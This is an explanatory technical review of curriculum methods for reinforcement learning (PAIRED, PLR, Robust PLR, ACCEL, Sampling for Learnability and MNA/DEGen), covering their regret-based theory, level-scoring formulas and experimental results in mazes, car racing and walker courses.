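PAIRED does not need a hand-set difficulty threshold. Dennis and colleagues contrast it with an earlier teacher, by Campero and colleagues, that chose goals for an agent in a similar grid world. That teacher's reward depended on whether the agent needed more or fewer steps than a threshold, which rose linearly during training regardless of how fast the agent was learning. PAIRED replaces the threshold with the antagonist's return. The criterion is still relative, but a level's score now depends on two agents and can change when either one learns.

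### What holds at equilibrium

PAIRED is a game between a student, an antagonist and a teacher. The players are at a Nash equilibrium when none of them can do better by changing only its own strategy. By Theorem 2 of the paper, the student plays a minimax regret policy at such an equilibrium if the teacher and the antagonist also couldn't do better by changing the level and the antagonist's policy together.

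The proof treats the teacher and the antagonist as one team, whose move m consists of a level and a policy for playing it. The team gains exactly what the student loses, so this is a two-player zero-sum game, and the minimax theorem applies. Written out, the argument is short. Let R(π, m) be the regret when the student plays π and the team plays m, and let (π\*, m\*) be the equilibrium. The team can't improve on m\*, so

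R(π\*, m\*) = max over m of R(π\*, m).

This is the student's worst-case regret. The student can't improve on π\* either, so for any other policy π,

R(π\*, m\*) ≤ R(π, m\*) ≤ max over m of R(π, m).

Therefore, no policy has a smaller worst-case regret than π\*. The team can choose any antagonist policy, including the best one for the level, so the result holds for true regret, not just for the gap to a weaker antagonist.

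This result depends heavily on the assumption about joint changes. Jiang describes an equilibrium that can arise without it, which the four levels can illustrate. Suppose both agents have mastered the short maze, both fail the long one, and the teacher builds only the short one. The teacher gains nothing by switching to the long maze because the antagonist fails there too, and the antagonist gains nothing by learning the long maze because the teacher never builds it. No player can gain by changing alone, yet the student's true regret on the long maze is still 0.4. Jiang reports that random starting weights and noise in the level-building process seem to prevent this in practice.

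Without the assumption, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the student does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist is weak. The student could always bring the gap to zero by copying the antagonist, and the teacher would already have moved to any level with a positive gap.

Theorem 2 also doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium. PPO updates three networks in small steps, each in response to the other two, and they may never settle. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning with several agents doesn't always converge. The theorem also doesn't cover the order of levels during training, which is what makes PAIRED a curriculum. And a student can have minimax regret while still doing worse than it needs to on levels other than the worst. The evidence for PAIRED as a training method therefore has to come mostly from experiments.

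### Results in mazes and on the hopper

Dennis and colleagues trained five students with each method, using different random seeds, and gave each student ten attempts at each test maze. PAIRED students reached the goal in 40% of attempts at Labyrinth and 18% at Maze. Students trained with the minimax adversary reached it in 10% and 0%, and those trained on random levels in 0% at both. PAIRED students also did much better than the others on a layout of 16 connected rooms. On easier layouts, the methods' results were closer.

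The percentages are imprecise because the 50 attempts come from only five training runs, and a student that has learned to explore a labyrinth will tend to succeed repeatedly. A 40% success rate could also come from two students that almost always succeed and three that almost always fail. The researchers chose PAIRED's settings partly by testing on other mazes, including a different labyrinth, though they searched the same range of settings for the minimax adversary. PAIRED's advantage over the two simple teachers is believable because it appears on all three hard layouts.

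The mazes changed during training much as the four-level example suggests. PAIRED's teacher began with few walls and short routes, then added walls and lengthened the routes as the agents improved. Its students learned to solve longer mazes than students trained with any other method in the comparison.

Dennis and colleagues also tried to improve the estimate of regret by making the antagonist harder to beat. In one version, a population of agents played each maze, and regret was the best agent's return minus the population's average. In another, two agents played and whichever did better counted as the antagonist. Both versions beat the minimax adversary and random levels on the hard mazes but did worse than ordinary PAIRED. The researchers explain that an agent can't form an alliance with the teacher if its role keeps changing. That fits the assumption in Theorem 2, although they tested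 it in only one kind of environment.

They also tested PAIRED on the simulated hopping robot, increasing the teacher's strength on the same schedule they used for the minimax adversary. The student and the antagonist practiced for 100 rounds without interference, then faced the same forces. At full strength, PAIRED's teacher could have made the task impossible, as the minimax adversary did, but forces that topple both robots produce no regret, and its student kept earning reward. PAIRED's students also did better when they changed the robot's mass and the friction of the ground.

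### Why learned teachers break down

The antagonist discourages PAIRED's teacher from building impossible levels, but the teacher still has to learn to build useful ones. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examines why this learning often fails. The teacher makes dozens of choices before it receives any reward, so it is hard to tell which wall made a maze good. The reward also depends on two agents that are both changing, so a maze that earned a high reward an hour ago may earn nothing now.

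In mazes, the main failure was entropy collapse. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over different actions. The teacher's entropy fell sharply during training, so it settled on a narrow set of designs before exploring many others. With a limit of 60 walls, its mazes became emptier over training, and students that practise in nearly empty rooms don't learn to navigate mazes.

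PAIRED failed differently in a car-racing simulator, where each level is a closed track drawn through 12 points and the car earns reward for covering new ground. Early in training, the teacher found tracks that the antagonist could drive and the student couldn't, and the student never caught up. The tracks had become much simpler after two million steps, but after five million the student still couldn't drive plain round tracks. The antagonist, trained on the same tracks with the same algorithm, could drive them easily.

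The teacher is rewarded for regret, and a round track that one agent can drive and the other can't has high regret, so the teacher kept building round tracks. In the four-level example, a student that practises the short maze soon learns it, and the teacher moves on. But PAIRED can't check whether the student is learning. If the student is stuck, a level can keep its high regret throughout training.

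#### Three repairs

Mediratta and colleagues tried three changes. The simplest was an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping a policy's choices spread out, which they gave to the teacher and both agents. The next was behavioural cloning, which trains an agent to imitate another's choices. PAIRED already has a suitable model to imitate, since the antagonist can drive the tracks on which the student fails. They added a term to the student's training loss,

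D_KL(π_A ‖ π_P),

which grows as the student's action probabilities π_P move away from the antagonist's, π_A. In a two-way version, the antagonist imitates the student as well. The third change replaced the learned teacher with a search through randomly generated and edited levels.

They tested the agents on 20 car tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits and on 12 unfamiliar mazes. Each method had ten training runs for the cars and five for the mazes. One group of maze students had trained with 25 walls, and another with 0 to 60. The table gives the average return for the cars and the average share of attempts solved for the mazes. Its last row shows the strongest rival in each case. Robust PLR and ACCEL both choose among levels by estimated regret, without a learned teacher.

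| Method | Cars | Mazes, 25 walls | Mazes, 0–60 walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| With entropy bonus | 498 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| With one-way cloning | 129 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| With two-way cloning | 220 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| With bonus and one-way cloning | 386 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| With bonus and two-way cloning | 641 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Rival | 531 (Robust PLR) | 0.64 (Robust PLR) | 0.61 (ACCEL) |

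The entropy bonus helped everywhere and accounts for most of the improvement on its own. Cloning was much less reliable, and when used alone it lowered results in the 25-wall mazes, where the two agents had been doing about equally well and had little to learn from each other. A different combination worked best in each of the three settings, so someone using PAIRED on a new problem would have to try several.

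The researchers also used three of the 20 tracks and three of the 12 mazes to choose their settings, which may have slightly inflated the results. This can't explain the lead in car racing, where the best version of PAIRED beat Robust PLR on 19 of the 20 tracks. In the mazes, PAIRED mostly closed the gap with its rivals but didn't overtake them. For the 0–60-wall mazes, it also trained for fewer simulation steps than ACCEL (250 million versus 400 million).

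Unmodified PAIRED solved Maze in at most 1% of attempts in these experiments, compared with 18% in 2020. The set-ups differed in several ways, but the amount of training probably explains part of the gap. According to Jiang, the 2020 figures came after 3 billion steps.

Replacing the learned teacher with a search raised PAIRED's score in the 0–60-wall mazes from 0.21 to 0.50, about as much as the entropy bonus did. Adding one-way cloning to the search gave 0.79 over ten runs, compared with 0.75 for ACCEL. That 0.04 lead means very little, because ACCEL had scored 0.61 in the earlier set of five runs. But the large gain over the original PAIRED suggests that the network that built the levels caused much of its poor performance, and that comparing the student with a second agent can still work well without that network.

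## PLR and ACCEL: ranking levels against one another

PAIRED trains two extra networks, a teacher and an antagonist, to find good levels for one student. Prioritized level replay (PLR) uses neither. It draws levels from a random generator, has the student play them, and returns most often to those where the student misjudged how well it would do. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel designed it in *Prioritized Level Replay* (2021) for simulators that build each level from a random seed and can rebuild it from that seed. Most procedurally generated games can do this, so PLR works without controlling how the generator makes levels.

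### Scoring a level by prediction errors

The student's value estimate V(s) predicts the remaining return from situation s. After each step, the training algorithm can compare that prediction with what followed:

δ_t = r_t + γ·V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

where r_t is the reward for step t and γ is the discount factor. If the student expected 0.5, received no reward and now expects 0.7, the error is about +0.2. PLR adds up the errors from step t to the end of the episode, multiplying each later one by a further factor of γλ, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. It then drops the sign of each sum and averages over the T steps of the episode:

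S = (1/T) · Σ_t |Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^(k−t) · δ_k|.

PPO already computes the inner sum for its own updates, so the score costs almost nothing extra.

Jiang and colleagues expect these errors to be largest at the edge of the student's ability. The student soon learns to predict failure on levels that are far too hard, because every attempt fails, and it correctly predicts success on levels it has mastered. On levels in between, its returns keep changing as it learns, and its predictions lag behind.

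When a student sometimes succeeds at a level and sometimes fails, the variation adds to the prediction error even if the prediction is up to date. Suppose success gives a return of 1 and failure gives 0, and the student succeeds with probability p and predicts exactly p at the start. The prediction is off by 1 − p in a fraction p of attempts and by p in the rest, so the average error is 2p(1 − p). That is 0.5 when p is one half, 0.18 when p is 0.1, and zero when the student always fails or always succeeds.

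Jiang and colleagues say that a good score should shrink as the student revisits a level, or a few levels will take over the replay. But if a coin toss inside the level decides the outcome, the same calculation gives an average error of 0.5 however long the student trains, so the score does not shrink.

### Choosing which level to replay

Before each episode, PLR decides at random whether to draw a new level or replay an old one. For replay, it ranks the old levels by score and gives each one a weight of (1/rank)^(1/β), where β is a setting called the temperature. Dividing each weight by the total gives a probability P_S. PLR also computes each level's staleness, the number of episodes since the student last played it, and divides that by the total staleness to get a second probability, P_C. The chance of replaying a level is

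P = (1 − ρ)·P_S + ρ·P_C,

where ρ sets how much staleness counts.

PLR needs the staleness term because a level's score reflects how the student performed when it last played that level. A maze that was far too hard early in training may be ideal 10,000 episodes later, and PLR can detect this only by replaying the maze.

Suppose there are three levels, last played 10, 20 and 70 episodes ago, with β = 1 and ρ = 0.3:

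| Level | Score | P_S (rank) | P_C (staleness) | Chance of replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 55% | 10% | 41% |
| B | 0.30 | 27% | 20% | 25% |
| C | 0.10 | 18% | 70% | 34% |

Only the order of the scores matters here. Scores of 0.005, 0.003 and 0.001 would give the same percentages.

The experiments used much lower temperatures than this example. With β = 0.1, the setting for Procgen, each level's weight is (1/rank)^10. The second-ranked level then gets 1/1,024 of the weight of the top-ranked level, so nearly all score-based replay goes to the top-ranked level until its score drops.

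### What PLR achieved on Procgen

Procgen is a set of 16 simple video games with procedurally generated levels. Jiang and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each game and tested them on unseen levels, with ten runs per method. On average, agents trained with PLR had test returns 28% higher than agents whose training levels were chosen uniformly at random. The improvement was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games.

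The average depends heavily on one game, BigFish, where the return rose from 3.7 to 10.9. Over the other 15 games, the average gain was about 17%, which is still a good result for a method that changes only the order of the levels. UCB-DrAC, which alters the images the agent sees in training, gained 30%, and the two together gained 76%.

PLR did considerably worse than uniform sampling when its replay formula used only scores or only staleness. Because the ranking is so steep, using only scores would have kept the student on very few levels, many of them with outdated scores.

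Jiang and colleagues also checked whether PLR moves from easy to hard levels. They used grid worlds whose levels have known difficulty grades, based for example on the number of rooms, and hid the grades from PLR. The replay probabilities gradually shifted towards the harder grades. In the hardest of these grid worlds, the shift began only after about 4,000 updates, so the ranking helped little while the student could do almost nothing.

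### Where the bar lies

With only 200 levels, PLR can keep them all. When the supply is unlimited, it keeps a buffer of fixed size, and once the buffer is full, a new level can enter only by replacing an old one. *PACE* (2026) keeps the buffer but introduces a different score. It uses the simplest version of the replacement rule, in which a new level replaces the lowest-scoring one if its own score is higher. The difficulty threshold is therefore the lowest score in the full buffer.

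Suppose the buffer holds three levels with scores of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. A new level with a score of 0.20 replaces the lowest-scoring one, which raises the entry threshold from 0.10 to 0.20. The next new level, D, scores 0.15 and isn't added. The student then trains on the three levels in the buffer, and when PLR scores them again, they get 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08, which lowers the threshold to 0.08. If the generator produces D again, D will enter the buffer, even if training has reduced its score to 0.10.

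POET's limits of 50 and 300 stay fixed while the agents' scores change. PLR ranks levels against one another instead of using a number chosen in advance, so its limit also changes, and nothing stops it from falling. If the student masters everything the generator can produce, some level will still rank first and get the largest share of score-based replay. Ranking is convenient for a curriculum because nobody has to retune it for a new game. It would be useless for setting a limit on harm, because that limit would move whenever the student changed.

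Jiang and colleagues published a slightly different rule, which compares the new level with the one least likely to be replayed. That level doesn't always have the lowest score. In the table above, it is B, with a 25% chance of being replayed. A new level scoring 0.20 would be rejected because B scores 0.30, even though C scores only 0.10.

This can happen often. Later maze experiments used a buffer of 4,000 levels with β and ρ both at 0.3. At those settings, rank contributes less than average staleness for every level below about 15th place. The level considered for replacement will therefore usually be one that the student played recently. The bar is still relative to the other levels, but it is noisier than if it were simply the lowest score.

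### Robust PLR: scoring new levels without training on them

The original PLR trains the student on both new random levels and replayed ones. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021), Jiang, Dennis and colleagues introduced Robust PLR, which trains the student only on replayed levels. The student still plays each new level so that PLR can score it, but those episodes don't update the policy. If half the episodes are on new levels, half the data isn't used for training.

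The reason comes from game theory. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues treat the original PLR as a game with two teachers. One supplies a share p of the training levels and maximises regret, while the other supplies the rest at random. They prove that at a Nash equilibrium, the student's worst-case regret is within

2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

of the lowest possible, where B⁻ and B⁺ are the lowest and highest possible returns. If returns run from 0 to 1 and p is one half, this margin is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1 anyway. If p is 1, the margin is zero and the student plays a minimax regret policy, as it does at PAIRED's equilibrium.

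A simplified version of their counterexample shows how random levels can pull the student away from that policy. Suppose there are two special levels, X and Y, and thousands of ordinary ones. Some policy gets a return of 1 on X and another gets 1 on Y, but no policy can do both. The best possible return on an ordinary level is 0.26. The student can toss a coin between the two specialist policies or use a more general strategy:

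| Strategy | Average return on X | Average return on Y | Return on ordinary levels | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Generalise | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

If half the training levels are X or Y and half are random, specialising earns 0.25 on average and generalising earns 0.26, so the student generalises. If all the training levels are X or Y, specialising earns 0.5, so the student specialises and has the smaller worst-case regret. Whether specialising makes a better agent depends on where people will use it, because generalising does better on nearly every level.

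Like PAIRED's theorem, this result doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, as Jiang, Dennis and colleagues acknowledge. It also assumes a teacher that finds the levels with the most regret anywhere in Θ. In practice, the buffer contains only the best levels the generator has produced, and PLR ranks them by estimated regret.

### Positive value loss

The original PLR score is a poor estimate of regret because it counts disappointments as much as pleasant surprises. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues warn that it can push training towards policies with erratic results. One of their replacements, positive value loss, keeps only the pleasant surprises:

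PVL = (1/T) · Σ_t max(Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^(k−t) · δ_k, 0).

If γ and λ are both 1, the inner sum is the return the student got from step t onwards minus the return it predicted. A step where the student predicted 0.3 and got 0.8 adds 0.5, and a step where it predicted 0.8 and got 0 adds 0.

Positive value loss replaces PAIRED's antagonist with the student's own better attempts as evidence of what is possible. It therefore misses solvable levels that the student never solves. In the earlier example with returns of 0 and 1, the average positive error at the start of an episode is p(1 − p), while the true regret on a solvable level is 1 − p. If the student succeeds in 5% of attempts, the average positive error is 0.0475 and the true regret is 0.95.

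A second replacement, MaxMC, subtracts the current prediction from the highest return the student has achieved on the level, so it still counts an early success even if the student can no longer repeat it. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues used MaxMC in mazes and positive value loss in car racing. *PACE* criticises scores like positive value loss because errors in the value estimate distort them. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) reports that a new estimate improves replay-based methods.

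### How Robust PLR performed

In the maze experiments, training mazes had up to 25 walls and each method had ten runs of 250 million steps. The average return over eight test mazes was 0.6 for Robust PLR, 0.5 for PLR, 0.4 for random levels and 0.2 for PAIRED. Robust PLR's lead over PLR was statistically significant when the two had the same number of policy updates, which meant giving Robust PLR twice as many steps. Both versions of PLR beat the results PAIRED reached after 3 billion steps.

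Jiang, Dennis and colleagues also found that in the 2020 comparison between PAIRED and random levels, PAIRED's teacher could place up to 50 walls, but the random mazes were limited to 25. When both had 50, random levels produced better students than PAIRED did. After about 500 million steps, students trained on random levels or with any of the replay methods solved nearly all the test mazes. Much of PAIRED's original advantage over random levels may therefore have come from the extra walls.

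The car-racing results are stronger evidence for Robust PLR. On the 20 tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits, it averaged 534, compared with 408 for PLR, 341 for random tracks and 19 for PAIRED. Robust PLR used the same amount of simulation as PLR and half as many policy updates. Giving PAIRED's teacher a replay buffer for each agent raised PAIRED's average to 293, still below random tracks.

These gains required extra computing time. On one type of GPU, 250 million steps in the mazes took about 40 hours with random levels, 100 with the PLR methods and 160 with the PAIRED methods.

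### ACCEL: editing the levels that score well

Robust PLR can only choose among the levels its generator produces. If useful levels are extremely rare, as orderly mazes are among random arrangements of walls, even a perfect ranking won't help much. ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), which Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes new levels by changing ones that have already scored well. It works as follows:

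1. Put some starting levels in the buffer, usually very simple ones such as empty rooms.
2. In 10–20% of rounds, draw a new level from the generator and score it without training on it.
3. In the other rounds, replay a level from the buffer and train the student on it.
4. After a replay, edit some or all of the replayed levels, score the results without training on them, and add those that score high enough.

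In mazes, ACCEL edits a level by making five random changes, each of which adds a wall, removes a wall or moves the goal. On the walker's courses, it makes three changes, each raising or lowering one setting, such as stump height, by a small step. ACCEL scores levels by positive value loss. The published pseudocode includes a "threshold" that a level must meet but gives no number for it. ACCEL's code is built on the code for Robust PLR, where the threshold depends on the levels already in the buffer.

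In the maze experiments, ACCEL edits levels that the student now handles well, because a few changes may make them challenging again. This assumes that a small edit to a level with high regret usually gives another level with high regret. The assumption is only roughly true in mazes, where one wall can seal off the goal and reduce the regret to zero. But a bad edit wastes only the attempt needed to score it, because the student doesn't train on the edited level unless it enters the buffer and is chosen for replay.

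Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues followed one maze through 63 generations of edits and tested four versions of the student on it, saved at different stages of training. At generation 27, all four could solve the maze, but the earliest version had the highest positive value loss. By generation 63, only the two latest versions got high returns. The maze had become harder roughly as the student improved, although ACCEL never measured its difficulty directly.

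### ACCEL in mazes and among lava

Students trained with ACCEL solved 90% of attempts on 12 test mazes, averaged over five runs, compared with 71% for Robust PLR. The result was similar, at 88%, when ACCEL started from random mazes instead of empty rooms. ACCEL's averages were lower in the later runs by Mediratta and colleagues, so the size of its lead is uncertain.

The researchers also tested the students on mazes of 51 × 51 tiles after training them only on 15 × 15 grids. ACCEL's students reached the goal in 53% of attempts and Robust PLR's in 25%, while the other methods failed. ACCEL's students had learned to roughly follow the left-hand wall, a rule that works in mazes of this kind at any size, given enough time. With only five runs per method, the gap may partly reflect how many students happened to learn such a rule. At 101 × 101, success fell to 7–8% for ACCEL and 4% for Robust PLR.

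To check that the edits were responsible, the researchers replaced them with an equal number of extra random levels. In shorter training runs, this lowered the average from 0.79 to 0.58. When they trained a network to choose the edits, the score was 0.74. As with PAIRED's teacher, learning to design levels worked no better than making random changes and then selecting among the results.

Another experiment used a 7 × 7 grid where touching lava ended the episode with no reward. ACCEL started with empty rooms but soon produced levels with more lava than any other method. Its students also did best in tests, solving 49% of levels with 10 lava tiles and 35% with up to 20, though some of these random test levels may have had no safe route. The curriculum increased the danger as the student improved, with no separate limit on how often the student could touch lava.

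### ACCEL and POET on the walker's terrain

Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues also trained walkers on POET's obstacle courses, with ten runs per method, and tested them on new courses that met all three of POET's conditions for "extremely challenging". ACCEL's walkers finished 12% of these courses, compared with 1% for Robust PLR and 2% for ALP-GMM, a teacher that adjusts its distribution of courses according to the student's recent performance.

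Starting with easy courses helped ACCEL considerably in a version of the task with eight settings per course. Its average return over six tests was 203 when it started with easy courses and 141 with random ones. Robust PLR averaged 103.

The researchers also recreated the settings of six extremely challenging courses that POET had solved. ACCEL's average success rate on them ranged from 0% to 12%, and nine of the ten walkers finished at least one course at least once in 100 attempts. The test was harder than POET's task because ACCEL's walkers faced a new arrangement of obstacles in each attempt, while each of POET's specialists faced only one. The results support the claim that ACCEL can generate courses as difficult as POET's, but a single ACCEL walker can't reliably cross them.

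ACCEL used far less simulation than POET, but the paper gives two figures for how much less. The figure in the introduction is under 0.05% of POET's total, with no step count. A later passage gives 2.07 billion steps for ACCEL in the eight-setting experiment, which is less than 0.5% of POET's total.

The second figure fits what Wang and colleagues reported about POET. A full run takes at most 516 billion steps (25,200 iterations × 20 agents × 512 attempts × 2,000 steps), and 2.07 billion is 0.4% of that. Counting the roughly 19,000 transfer tests per run would lower the share to about 0.2%, so the figure of 0.05% is probably a mistake. The experiment with POET's own course settings ran for 50,000 updates instead of 30,000. At the same rate, it would have taken about 3.5 billion steps, or 0.7% of POET's training steps.

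### Keeping the buffer varied

Editing can fill the buffer with closely related levels. In the lava experiment, descendants of a few starting levels came to dominate a buffer of 4,000 levels with no new random ones. A buffer of 10,000 with some new random levels stayed more varied, and its students did better in tests. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues suspect that larger level spaces will need an explicit reward for variety, which POET already had. *TRACED* (2025) describes one such method, CENIE, which ranks levels by both novelty and regret.

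Other kinds of training also use the buffer. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses PLR's formula to choose which levels to replay. In *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025), the agent practises inside a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will respond, and each entry in the buffer is a starting situation and a number of steps to imagine.

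## What the difficulty scores measure, and where training stalls

PLR and ACCEL rank levels by estimated regret. If the estimate is poor, the top-ranked levels may not be the ones with the most regret. Even if the estimate is accurate, the student may have nothing left to learn from the levels with the most regret. A better score fixes only the first problem, and it can make the second worse by leading the teacher to levels where the student can't improve.

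### Scores that favour mastered levels

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked which levels the usual scores pick out. They built JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot drives to a goal while avoiding obstacles, using only laser range readings to sense its surroundings. They trained robots using PLR with the MaxMC score, took the best policy and ran it on random levels. From these runs they chose 2,500 levels, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate. They then ran the policy on each level again and compared the level's scores with the robot's success rate.

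If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the regret on a solvable level is 1 minus the success rate. A good estimate of regret should therefore fall as the success rate rises, but the MaxMC estimate rose slightly. Positive value loss was a little better at finding levels the robot solved only some of the time, but it was so noisy that levels the robot had already mastered often ranked alongside them.

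The researchers suspect that the value estimate is the cause, because a robot that sees so little of the map can't predict its return well. Suppose it predicts 0.6 at the start of every level. MaxMC subtracts the prediction from the best return so far, so a mastered level scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and a level the robot has never solved scores 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. In that case, MaxMC sorts levels by whether the robot has ever solved them, which puts the easy ones near the top.

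The same constant prediction of 0.6 also distorts positive value loss. With accurate predictions, a mastered level would score 0 at the start of an episode, and a level the robot solves half the time would score 0.25. With the constant prediction, each success exceeds the predicted value by 0.4. The mastered level therefore scores 0.4 and the half-solved one 0.2, which reverses their ranking.

The correlations come from a single policy in one simulator, so they are weak evidence about regret estimates in general. Training students with other scores gives stronger evidence.

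### Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues instead score levels without the value estimate. The student plays a level several times, and the teacher calculates the success rate p and the level's learnability, p(1 − p).

| Success rate p | Learnability p(1 − p) | Regret if the level is solvable, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

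Learnability and regret are both low for levels the student has mastered, but levels it rarely solves have low learnability and high regret. For example, a success rate of 0.1 gives the same learnability as 0.9 but nine times the regret.

One argument for the formula p(1 − p) is that p is the chance of a successful attempt to learn from and 1 − p is the room for improvement, so their product roughly measures expected improvement. The product is also the variance of a result that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it is zero when every attempt ends the same way.

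Rutherford and colleagues trace the idea of training on intermediate difficulty to 2018 work by Carlos Florensa and colleagues, whose system, Goal GAN, generated goals that an agent could reach some of the time. The formula p(1 − p) comes from ProCuRL, which Georgios Tzannetos and colleagues published in 2023. They showed that in two simple learning settings, choosing the task with the highest p(1 − p) is the same as choosing the one with the greatest expected improvement at the next step. Because this rule looks only one step ahead, it may not produce the best curriculum. ProCuRL also picks from a fixed pool of tasks and aims for a good average over that pool, whereas Rutherford and colleagues wanted students that could cope with the worst levels in an almost unlimited supply.

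Their method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), is simple. With the default settings, it works as follows:

1. Generate 5,000 random levels and run the current policy on each for 2,000 steps, without training on them.
2. Work out p(1 − p) for each level and keep the 1,000 with the highest values.
3. Train for 50 rounds. Each round uses 256 levels, half drawn at random from the 1,000 and half newly generated.
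4. Discard the 1,000 levels and start again.

SFL doesn't need PLR's staleness term because it regularly replaces all its scores. Its difficulty threshold is the learnability of the 1,000th most learnable level in the latest batch. This threshold is relative and, as with PLR, nothing stops it from falling.

Scoring takes 10 million simulated steps each time SFL rebuilds its collection. This is practical in JaxNav because it runs many copies of the simulation at once on a GPU, and updating the network takes most of the computing time anyway. SFL ran fewer updates in the single-robot experiments so that its total computing time matched ACCEL's. Robust PLR took 80% longer than SFL. SFL would compare less well on a slow simulator.

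### Testing students on their own worst levels

Researchers usually test students on a few hand-designed mazes. Rutherford and colleagues object that the choice of mazes is arbitrary and that such a test doesn't check whether students perform well on the worst solvable levels, which is the main promise of regret-based teachers.

They instead generate 10,000 random solvable levels and let the student try each one ten times. They pick out the α% of levels on which it did worst, run the student on those again and report its average success rate in the new attempts. This is the conditional value at risk, a measure from financial risk analysis. The second set of attempts matters because some levels get into the worst group by bad luck. A student that solves a level half the time has about a one in a thousand chance of failing all ten attempts, so with 10,000 levels this is likely to happen on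 some of them.

In single-robot JaxNav, with ten runs per method, students trained with SFL, PLR, ACCEL or random levels had similar average success rates over all 10,000 levels, but the SFL students did better on the worst levels over a wide range of α. In the grid-maze experiments, most methods likewise scored about the same on the human-designed mazes, but SFL was clearly ahead on each student's worst levels.

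The gap was clearer with four robots on the same map, where PLR and ACCEL did no better than random levels and SFL beat all three over five runs. SFL also beat PLR and random levels in XLand-Minigrid, a family of grid worlds where both the rules and the layout vary.

#### A control with true regret

SFL might have won because learnability is a better target than regret, or because PLR and ACCEL estimate regret badly. To separate these explanations, Rutherford and colleagues kept SFL's procedure but replaced p(1 − p) with 1 − p and allowed only solvable levels, which made the score very close to true regret. In single-robot JaxNav, this variant was the only method that matched SFL on both the worst-case test and the human-designed levels.

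This is the paper's best evidence that the regret estimates are at fault. The control collected and replayed levels the same way as SFL, so the comparison tests only the score, and true regret worked well as a score.

The same score gave poor results when levels could be unsolvable. A sealed maze has a success rate of zero, so 1 − p gives it the highest possible score, although its true regret is zero. The success rate alone can't distinguish a sealed maze from a very hard one. Learnability is zero for both, so SFL avoids impossible levels but also skips solvable ones that the student has never solved. Minimal criterion coevolution has the same limitation. In JaxNav, at least, a path search can distinguish impossible levels from very hard ones.

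SFL also needs levels that end in clear success or failure and don't depend on luck, because learnability, like PLR's original score, stays high on a level decided by a coin toss. For tasks with graded scores, Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the return over repeated attempts, though they didn't test it. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* adopted learnability as its score because of their findings, and other researchers use it to pick problems for training language models.

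### Better estimates of regret

Learnability needs many attempts per level, so it may still be worth estimating regret from one or two. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, published in January 2026, proposes a score called maximised negative advantage (MNA). Positive value loss is high on levels where the student does better than it predicted, but on hard levels the student tends to do worse. MNA is meant to identify levels where the student had a chance to do well and lost it.

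Let R_t(k) be the return the student could expect from step t, judging from k steps later. It consists of the rewards collected in those k steps plus the value estimate at the end of them, all discounted. MNA compares the best of these judgements with the last one:

G_t(n) = max over k ≤ n of R_t(k) − R_t(n).

It takes a weighted average over n, with weights (1 − λ)λ^n, and then averages over all the steps of the episode.

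Suppose a student predicts a return of 0.3 at the start of a maze and 0.6 at a junction, then takes a wrong turn and never reaches the goal. The highest prediction in the episode is 0.6 and the final return is 0, so the gap is 0.6. Positive value loss is zero because nothing went better than predicted. If the level has no randomness and the prediction at the junction was right, the gap is evidence of real regret. A policy worth 0.6 must then exist, since the student could walk to the junction again and carry on from there.

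The argument fails if the value estimate is too high. In a sealed maze, any positive estimate is too high because the student cannot reach the goal. MNA therefore gives a score of zero to any level the student has never solved.

The same paper changes how a learned teacher builds levels. PAIRED's teacher gets a single reward for a whole maze. In Dynamic Environment Generation (DEGen), the teacher fills in tiles only as they come into the student's view, so it never has to learn from walls the student didn't see. After each addition, it gets a reward equal to the part of the regret score that builds up before its next move.

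The researchers trained students on 13 × 13 grids in two kinds of maze, with eight runs per method. In the second kind, some levels have a locked door between the student and the goal, and the student has to fetch a key first. Few random levels are like this, but all the test levels were. The researchers also tried a version of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked tiles. The table gives the average share of test levels solved:

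| Method and score | Mazes | Mazes with a key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| SFL | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| PLR, positive value loss | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| PLR, MaxMC | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| PLR, MNA | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| ACCEL, MNA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| DEGen, MNA | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.49 |

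In the key mazes, choosing levels by a bad score was much worse than choosing them at random. Students trained by PLR with positive value loss solved 3% of the test levels, compared with 52% for students trained on random levels. Changing only the score to MNA raised PLR's result to 84%. SFL did worse than MNA, perhaps because its learnability score uses only the final outcome.

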